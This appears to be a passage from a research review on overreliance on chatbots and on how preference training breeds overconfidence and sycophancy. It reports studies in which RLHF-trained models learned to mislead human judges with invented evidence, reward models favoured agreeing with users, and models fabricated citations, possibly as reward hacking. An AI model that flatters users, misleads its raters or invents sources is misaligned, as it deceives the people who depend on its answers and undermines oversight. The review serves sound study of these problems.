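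The warnings did not reliably change how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. They also did not change how understood people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making people feel understood.

The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, and lowered people's belief that they had been right by nearly as much, 0.08 and 0.09. The margins of error for that belief include effects of up to 0.20. The researchers had decided before the experiment that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, so they can't rule out a useful effect on this measure. Even so, warnings most likely do very little to reduce the chatbot's influence.

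A fixed banner also gives the same warning whether the chatbot's agreement is deserved or flattery. Some participants must have been in the right, and a stronger warning could have led them to abandon a sound judgement. The experiment could not measure that harm, because the chatbot took everyone's side and nobody established who had been right.

In an experiment by Puppart and Aru, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, a short lesson on AI beforehand did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

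### Confidence labels and coloured text

Unlike a fixed warning, a label can change from one answer to the next. Warren and colleagues tested several kinds, which they call factuality indicators, with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of one question with a right or wrong answer. The wrong answers were advice to water a snake plant every day, an incorrect solution to a school physics problem, and a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. Some participants saw a confidence rating, in words or as a percentage, with the answer. Others saw icons for sources, with or without a sentence about how well the sources agreed, and a control group saw only the answer.

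When participants were not told which answers were right, they could barely distinguish them from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on a five-point scale and wrong answers at 3.63. Labelling an answer high-confidence rather than low-confidence raised its rating by the same amount, 0.15 points. The researchers had assigned these labels without regard to whether the answer was right, and the effect was about the same for right and wrong answers. Low-confidence labels therefore made participants doubt right answers about as much as wrong ones.

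A real product would try to put low confidence on its wrong answers. If its indicator were correct for a share *s* of both right and wrong answers, and people reacted as they did in this experiment, the difference between their ratings of right and wrong answers would be about

$$0.15 + 0.15\,(2s-1)$$

A perfect indicator would raise the difference between people's ratings of right and wrong answers from 0.15 to 0.30 points, so they would still rate the two much alike. An indicator that was correct 80% of the time would raise the difference to 0.24, and one that was no better than chance would not change it. But participants saw only one example each, and people who used a good indicator for weeks might learn to take it more seriously.

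The effect may be weak partly because people interpret confidence ratings differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. A high rating could increase overreliance in users like her.

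Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. Trust now differed by 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. It fell further among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues see this as a reason to be conservative with confidence ratings. But high ratings had improved people's first impressions, so the extra fall may largely reflect the loss of that advantage.

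Coloured highlighting can point to the doubtful part of an answer. In Li and Aral's experiment, green marked statements for which Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or none. Highlighting lowered trust more than anything else in their table. They say it does so whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but nearly all the drop seems to come from answers with only orange marks. Trust in these was 0.34 points lower than in answers with both colours. If about half of the highlighted answers had only orange marks, highlighting in both colours hardly changed trust.

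Lower trust in an answer full of disputed claims may be good, but Li and Aral did not measure whether people accepted the true statements and rejected the false ones. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of the output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject right answers.

### Answering first, or waiting

Some remedies leave the answer unchanged but make people think before they use it. For example, a program can ask users for their own answer before showing the AI's, or make them wait to see it. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded that they can reduce overreliance when people make decisions with AI. The study predates ChatGPT, and a chatbot that gives arguments for its answers may be harder to resist than earlier systems.

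In several experiments already described, participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, but some still relied on it too much or too little. Many of the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues gave up correct answers they had been sure of, while the workers in Almog's experiment stuck to their own answers too often. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so answering first may still have helped.

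The harm a pause does depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the earlier example, the user with 100 answers scored 81 with the chatbot's help, after giving up 10 correct answers and accepting 26 corrections. If a compulsory pause made her keep her own answer in a fifth of both kinds of case, she would save 2 correct answers but miss about 5 corrections, and her score would fall to about 78. The pause would raise her score only if it made her more than 2.6 times as likely to keep her own answer when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

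## How raters' judgements shape what chatbots say

Like users, many raters who help train chatbots judge answers partly by how they sound, because checking facts takes time and often specialist knowledge. If raters favour answers that sound confident or agree with the user, preference training will teach chatbots to write such answers even when they are wrong.

### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's habit

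Suppose two answers give the same date for a battle, but one of them begins with "I'm not certain, but". Raters pick the plain one 55% of the time, which is barely a preference. The reward-model formula given earlier, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, turns this preference into a difference in scores:

$$r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{hedged}} = \ln\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right) = 0.20$$

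The hedge therefore costs an answer 0.2 points. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe an idealised version of preference training, in which the new probability of each answer *y* depends on its old probability and its score:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If two answers differ only in that one includes a hedge, training multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving the unhedged answer by (0.55/0.45)^β. The table shows the result for a chatbot that initially hedged half of its answers.

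| Training pressure β | Answers hedged after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 2% |

When the pressure, β, is 1, the chatbot hedges as often as raters chose the hedged answer. When β is higher, it hedges much less often, although no rater wanted hedges to disappear.

Raters also prefer correct answers, usually by a wider margin. If they pick a right answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, a right answer scores 1.39 points higher, and the same training makes the chatbot more accurate wherever it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But hedges are most useful where it can't. If every hedge loses a flat 0.2 points, the chatbot scores best by stating the most likely answer without a hedge, whether that answer has a 99% or a 40% chance of being right.

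Hedging raises a chatbot's ratings only if raters mark down confident errors more than hedged ones, which requires them to notice the errors. Suppose a hedge raises an answer's score by 0.6 points when the rater spots a mistake and lowers it by 0.2 points otherwise. Hedging then raises the average score only if there is more than a 25% chance that the answer is wrong and the rater notices. If the rater catches 40% of mistakes, the answer must be more than 62.5% likely to be wrong.

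### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines which errors lower raters' scores most. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts, most of them written by language models, an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

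In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. They then checked some of the answers and found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, though the researchers found fewer. The crowdworkers seem to have taken a hesitant tone as a sign of mistakes.

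Answers that raters found assertive also got higher scores for quality (r = 0.68), but this correlation is weaker evidence, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. Working conditions can add to the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features.

*Relying on the Unreliable* looked for the same bias against hedging in four sets of preference data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that lost a comparison and 4.47% of those that won. When a hedged text met a plain one, it won 9% less often. Raters disliked doubt but didn't favour explicit certainty, since phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the losing texts. A chatbot that learns to leave out hedges may mislead users as much as one that claims to be certain, because users relied on plain statements about as often as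 on emphatic ones.

The bias was much larger in a reward model trained on these data. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged answers means that raters would pick the plain answer 99.7% of the time. Real raters picked it far less often. A small bias among raters can therefore grow in the reward model before anyone trains a chatbot with it. The test may exaggerate this growth, because it used questions about capital cities and scored openings such as "I think it's". Still, the behaviour of finished models is consistent with the finding. GPT-3 and Llama 2 models without preference training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while those with it expressed certainty more often.

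### Agreeing with the user

Raters' choices may also explain some sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Shapira and colleagues add that this preference held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions.

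They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The same procedure can teach a chatbot to flatter people or to correct them, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher. A chatbot that almost never agrees with a falsehood also has little sycophancy to amplify. Under light training, the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the chatbot agrees at the start. If *p* is 1% instead of 50%, the same difference in reward has about a twenty-fifth of the effect.

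Raters may have no general preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons and found that ties were the most common result in each. In one dataset, with annotators from five countries, agreement made almost no difference overall. Where the data did favour agreement, that result depended on the mix of claims, users and instructions to annotators.

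The same paper suggests that chatbots could become sycophantic even when raters' judgements are sound. Suppose users are right in 90 of 100 conversations, and raters correctly prefer agreement in those 90 and disagreement in the other 10. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn to score agreement ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 points higher than disagreement. A chatbot trained on that score will agree with almost everyone.

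Users' own ratings may encourage sycophancy more than those of paid raters. Shapira and colleagues expect it to be worse when people judge answers to their own questions, since they may believe a mistake the question contains, but this hasn't been tested in their work. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI's own reports attribute such problems to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

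### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models against imperfect rewards and then had people judge the results. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with a model's argument to help them. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The table shows the change in how often people approved of the model's output and in how often they accepted it when it was wrong, which is the overreliance rate.

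| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and their faulty programs passed the few tests the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

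The reading experiments had a serious flaw, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the passages at all, so the model could only learn to sound right. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems. One of the original researchers replied that the reward model's limited view was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

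They repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

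The original experiment still usefully shows what happens when neither the model nor the grader can find the truth. This happens with some real questions, such as when a rater has to judge an obscure medical claim. But no sensible developer would train mostly on such questions, so the rise of 18 to 24 percentage points is little evidence about ordinary chatbots.

Raters who don't open links could encourage invented references in the same way. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them. A program that scored only surface features of citations, not whether the works existed, gave the later models' output the higher score 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. But asking for citations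 also increased fabrication in the later models, so they may have been following instructions to supply some. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could establish the cause.

### Newer reward models

Newer reward models still penalise expressions of doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the model from *Relying on the Unreliable* and four newer ones on questions with known answers. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it out fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge.

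Fein and colleagues partly removed this bias without new training data from raters. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and subtracted it before the model scored an answer. Afterwards, the reward models still favoured unhedged wording on questions they got right, but favoured hedged wording on questions they got wrong. Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected scores.

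Sycophancy was harder to remove. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly, a user's wrong suggestion led it to favour the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model did worst, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. Subtracting the "agreement" direction lowered the reward models' scores for agreeing with users who were right. A chatbot trained that way might flatter users less but also fail to admit its mistakes.

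### Teaching caution

The arithmetic of preference training is the same when raters prefer caution. If raters prefer "I don't know" to a guess 55% of the time on unanswerable questions, training at β = 10 will raise the share of such replies from 50% to 88%. Raters can also teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or to accept a valid correction. The experiment by Shapira and colleagues is evidence of this, since reward models generally scored corrections of the user's mistake higher on the other 60–70% of questions.

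*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that toxic answers were more likely to lose comparisons and that refusing made little difference. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered ratings more than any other error, but they counted only refusals of reasonable requests. Developers' instructions may matter as much as raters' tastes. The makers of some newer reward models selected training data to stop the models favouring long answers, and these models now penalise length so much that they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long right one. Selecting data can clearly reverse a bias, and even go too far. *Relying on the Unreliable* suggests selecting data to counter the bias against hedged answers, and training annotators to recognise their dislike of doubt.

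### Automatic checking and AI raters

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes training on automatically checked answers as the standard method for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This training removes the influence of raters' preference for confident wording, but it introduces another cause of overconfidence. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so the model loses nothing by guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out.

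*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that this kind of training made a small open model better at mathematics but also overconfident, even in its wrong answers. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its users would see fewer errors but have less warning when an answer was wrong.

One remedy is to make the model state its confidence *c* and to include that in the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example, in which *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

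$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence earns 0.20 points on average, while claiming 60% earns 0.36. The model scores highest by giving both its most likely answer and its true confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods of this sort reduce accuracy somewhat, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that a newer one improves both accuracy and calibration. Automatic checks can't score condolence letters or career advice, which have no single right answer, so developers still need someone or something to judge them.

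AI raters can do that work, but they have their own biases. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined answers about images that GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, the opposite of the human bias. AI judges could also favour hedged and wordier answers even when the answers said the same thing about the image. A chatbot trained on such ratings might hedge whether or not it had reason to, and users would learn to ignore its hedges.

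### When raters rely on AI

Developers can also show human annotators an AI's suggestion and ask them to correct it. This is faster than starting from scratch, but the annotators may rely on the suggestion too much. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. Everyone checked ten tables, and the results count only the last seven, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one.

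Annotators handled about two-thirds of these correctly. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. Just 21% of annotators accepted the one correct suggestion that required specialist knowledge.

Half of the annotators had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the others, as expected if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no consistent difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This fits the experiments in which students without feedback ignored an adviser's record, since the annotators never learned the correct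 answers either.

Attitudes towards AI made more difference. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. Those who had not taken the survey performed much like this more favourable group.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say how many of the errors the suggestions caused. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) made that comparison, with raters who judged whether statements were factually correct. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than those who worked alone. Showing raters arguments for both sides avoided this harm, but it also didn't help when the AI was right, so they may have ignored the arguments.

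An error that annotators miss becomes a "correct" example for the next model. Developers often ask several people to label the same item, which works well when people make different mistakes but less well when they have all seen the same wrong suggestion. Suppose three annotators check each suggestion independently, with the success rates that Beck and colleagues found, and the majority decides. The share of wrong digits that get through falls from 18% with one annotator to 9%, but for errors that require knowledge of the rules, it rises from 69% to 77%, because most annotators miss them. Their agreement would make these wrong labels look reliable, and adding more annotators with the same training would let even more of them through.

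## Conversation logs, surveys and court records

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and knew the right answers. In everyday use, people ask their own questions and usually nobody marks the answers. To study everyday use, researchers can read conversation logs, ask people about their habits, or collect errors that became public. The results differ a lot, partly because each method misses different things.

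### Scrutiny inside the chat

For the AI Fluency Index report, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude. The main text dates the conversations to one week in January 2026, but a footnote gives the year as 2025. Anthropic used a language model to check each conversation for 11 user behaviours, such as stating a goal, giving an example or questioning Claude's reasoning.

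In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in these conversations gave more instructions. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they examined the result less. They were 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

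Whether those gaps are large depends on how common the behaviours are. Anthropic found that users who kept refining Claude's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the same difference as 14.7 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that users questioned Claude's reasoning in about 13% of conversations with an artifact and 16% of the others. The same calculation suggests they noticed missing context in about 16% and 21%, respectively. So scrutiny was roughly a fifth to a quarter less common when Claude produced an artifact.

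The difference may be slightly larger than it looks. Users refined Claude's work 9.7 percentage points more often when there was an artifact, and users who refine its work tend to notice missing context more often, by 17.1 points. From that alone, we would expect users to notice missing context about 1.7 points more often with an artifact, but they noticed it 5.2 points less often.

Anthropic suggests that polished documents may make people careless, but this evidence doesn't establish that, and Anthropic also offers two other possible explanations. People may ask for artifacts when facts matter less, such as when designing an app's layout. They may also check artifacts outside the chat. A programmer tests code by running it, and if it works, she has no reason to tell Claude. If four in every 100 users moved their fact-checking out of the chat, that would account for the 3.7-point gap. An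 experimenter could isolate the effect of polish by randomly giving people the same text as either a chat reply or a finished document and counting the errors they accept.

Anthropic also didn't record whether Claude was right, so the index measures visible scrutiny, not overreliance. The index included only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out people who asked one question and left, whether they accepted the answer or checked it elsewhere.

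### Handing over personal judgements

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for a different sort of reliance. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude. A language model rated each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

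Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common on personal subjects, at about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% on health and wellness, compared with less than 1% on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

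In the relationship conversations, users asked whether a partner was manipulative, whether they themselves were in the wrong, and exactly what to write back. Claude sometimes called the partner toxic or narcissistic and wrote a complete message to send. This is overreliance in the sense of using a chatbot for something it can't do well, since it has heard only one side of the quarrel. The risk of false beliefs came more often from Claude agreeing with what users already thought than from invented facts, which were rare. An experiment that plants factual errors would therefore miss most of this.

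Users rarely pushed back when Claude passed moral judgement, but this finding partly reflects how the conversations were rated. A conversation counted as moderate or severe when the user kept treating Claude as the judge of right and wrong, so one in which the user argued back would more likely have been rated milder. The figures therefore don't show how often people in general resist a chatbot's opinion.

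Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken steps that didn't reflect their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote, then returned to say "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these rates a lower bound, because most people who regret a message don't return to the same chat to report it.

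Mistakes by the rating model could push the estimates the other way. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a weak test when the scale has only four levels. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases of possible false belief.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Shapira and colleagues had expected sycophancy to be worse when people judge answers to their own questions, and this result is consistent with that, though only some users leave ratings. Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects a change in the models, in users' trust in them, or in the kind of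 person who leaves feedback.

### Trust by subject

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Each person rated several sources of information, including chatbots, on two of six subjects.

| Subject | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
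| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

People generally trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers, television and social media. Trusting a source "somewhat" may be about right if it is usually correct, so the high figures in the first column aren't evidence that people trust chatbots too much.

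Trust was lowest for personal relationships, the subject on which Sharma and colleagues found that users most often handed over their judgement. The two findings may reflect different groups of people. Only 31% of regular users in the British survey turned to chatbots for personal support even occasionally, and those who did may trust chatbots more than other people do. But people may also rely on advice they don't especially trust. Enock and Margetts point out that someone may choose a source that is available and "trusted enough" over a better one that is harder to reach, and chatbots are available at night, when most friends are asleep.

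Depending on the subject, the odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times higher among people who used them at least weekly. This may be because using a chatbot builds trust, or because people who trust chatbots use them more. Experience doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who were more familiar with chatbots did worse on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

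Because more frequent users trust chatbots more, the table probably overstates trust in the country as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited people through an online research platform, and 93% of their whole sample had used a chatbot, with about 68% using one at least weekly. In an Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite, 58% of the public had used one and 35% did so weekly. If only 35% of the sample had been weekly users, trust in chatbots on health would be roughly 57% instead of 67%.

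### A trust scale and some interviews from China

For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school. Many said they checked AI output more carefully when more was at stake, which is sensible on the cost-benefit account. One didn't worry about facts in a made-up story but was wary of AI-written news. Another used AI drafts for unimportant work but compared specialised answers with academic sources.

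The researchers then built a ten-item trust questionnaire and gave it to 934 people. Seven items cover what respondents think of AI now, such as whether it performs consistently or can show warmth. The other three cover whether respondents would trust it more if it explained itself or gave sources. These three items make up a third of the overall score, although someone who trusts no chatbot at all could agree with all of them. When the researchers analysed the parts of the scale together, people who scored higher on these three items used AI less.

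People who rated their own AI literacy higher scored much higher on the scale (β = 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match if no other factor were involved). Both measures come from the same questionnaire, so people who tend to agree with statements may score high on both. Literate users could also have good reason to trust AI if they know which tasks it does well. The experiments described earlier linked AI literacy both to overestimating one's own score and to resisting wrong answers. High trust among people who feel well informed could therefore be justified or overconfident, and a survey can't show which without testing the answers those people rely on.

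### What people say about checking

In the survey described earlier, which found no link between trust and checking, Pyae also asked 153 people whether they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and 67.3% agreed that they did. When asked which kinds of output they *always* verify, 68.0% chose factual content, 51.6% numbers, 47.7% work-related output and 36.6% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verified anything.

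Some respondents must have used "always" loosely, because at least 16% ticked factual content but not numbers, and a wrong date or price is a factual error too. The question was also worded as if everyone verifies something, and ticking a box is an easy way to look responsible. The respondents were an unusual group as well. Pyae recruited them from technology-oriented online communities, 70% were students, and two-thirds used chatbots every day.

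However, their comments make the high figures more believable. Several described checking as a routine that had little to do with distrust, and one wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot if they had given it all the necessary data but always checked the response. Pyae compares this to a good writer who proofreads her own letters without thinking that she is bad at spelling. Respondents most often named mathematical mistakes and invented references as reasons for doubt, so many had evidently caught some.

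### Surveys and the people behind the model

None of these surveys covered what people know about data workers. Enock and Margetts asked about use, trust, benefits and risks, and Pyae asked about users' own habits. Other researchers may have asked, but these surveys provide no evidence for the critics' claim about the public. If most users already know that people write and rate examples for chatbots, hiding that work can't be misleading many of them.

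In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works. Over that period, the metaphors became warmer and more human-like. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. The survey didn't ask about hidden workers. Respondents could have described them in a metaphor, but a person may know that annotators exist without thinking of them when asked for one.

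One of the Chinese interviewees distrusted AI in general because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. Knowing about the people behind the model lowered this person's trust, but the objection was to how companies had treated the artists, not to the accuracy of the answers. A survey of the public would need to ask about fair treatment and accuracy separately. It would also need to distinguish people who correctly believe that workers help train chatbots from people who believe that workers type the replies.

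### Invented citations in court

Court records provide some of the clearest public evidence of overreliance. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist has almost certainly not read it, and opponents and judges can discover the error by looking up the citation.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing several cases that ChatGPT had made up. In his order of June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel saw nothing wrong in principle with using a reliable AI tool, but he held that lawyers remain responsible for what they file. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes him as saying that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel faulted the lawyers for submitting the cases and for standing by them after the airline and the court had questioned them, and he imposed a $5,000 fine.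 One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was.

Later penalties have been much larger. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that an Oregon lawyer was ordered to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Yet even lawyers who have been caught don't always look up the cases afterwards. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted to revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The new version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but still misdescribed the cases.

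Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that nearly all the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. They may check their work less than lawyers in large firms, have fewer colleagues to catch their mistakes, or use AI for different work.

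The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but some of the fall is probably due to delays in recording cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

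### The missing denominator

A count of bad filings can't show how often people file them. The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

$$\text{recorded cases} = F \times a \times e \times d$$

Here *F* is the number of court filings, *a* is the share written with AI, *e* is the share of those that contain an invented citation, and *d* is the share of filings with such citations that a court notices and writes about. If courts write about one in five, the 376 cases in the third quarter would represent 1,880 filings. That would be 3.8% of the filings written with AI if there were 50,000 of them that quarter, or 0.4% if there were 500,000. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", and the lower rate would support his view.

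Several researchers have tried to estimate *a*. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) finds that the share of sampled US federal complaints with AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (2026) uses writing features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and finds a net rise of 13.9% in AI-like complaints among those not written on a standard form. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara county in California. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

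Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. False alarms were probably not a big problem for Shah and Levy, whose detector flagged only one of about 800 complaints from before chatbots. But it may have missed a lot of AI text, in which case their 18% estimate is too low. These estimates also concern complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Invented cases are a greater danger in briefs, which argue from earlier decisions. A person may also use AI to improve her sentences without asking it for any law.

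Even a perfect estimate of *e* would not give the overreliance rate, because the database contains only the wrong answers that people accepted. If a lawyer checks ten citations and deletes two that are invented, no court will learn of them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Hicks reports that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI at work. Unless the tools have become far more accurate, lawyers must be catching many errors, or courts must be missing them.

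The database also can't show underreliance or the benefits of AI. Shah and Levy found that people representing themselves brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 financial year, excluding prisoners' cases, up from a steady level of about 11%. Some of them may have had a sound claim and no money for a lawyer. A person who didn't trust a chatbot's correct advice and never sued would leave no record.

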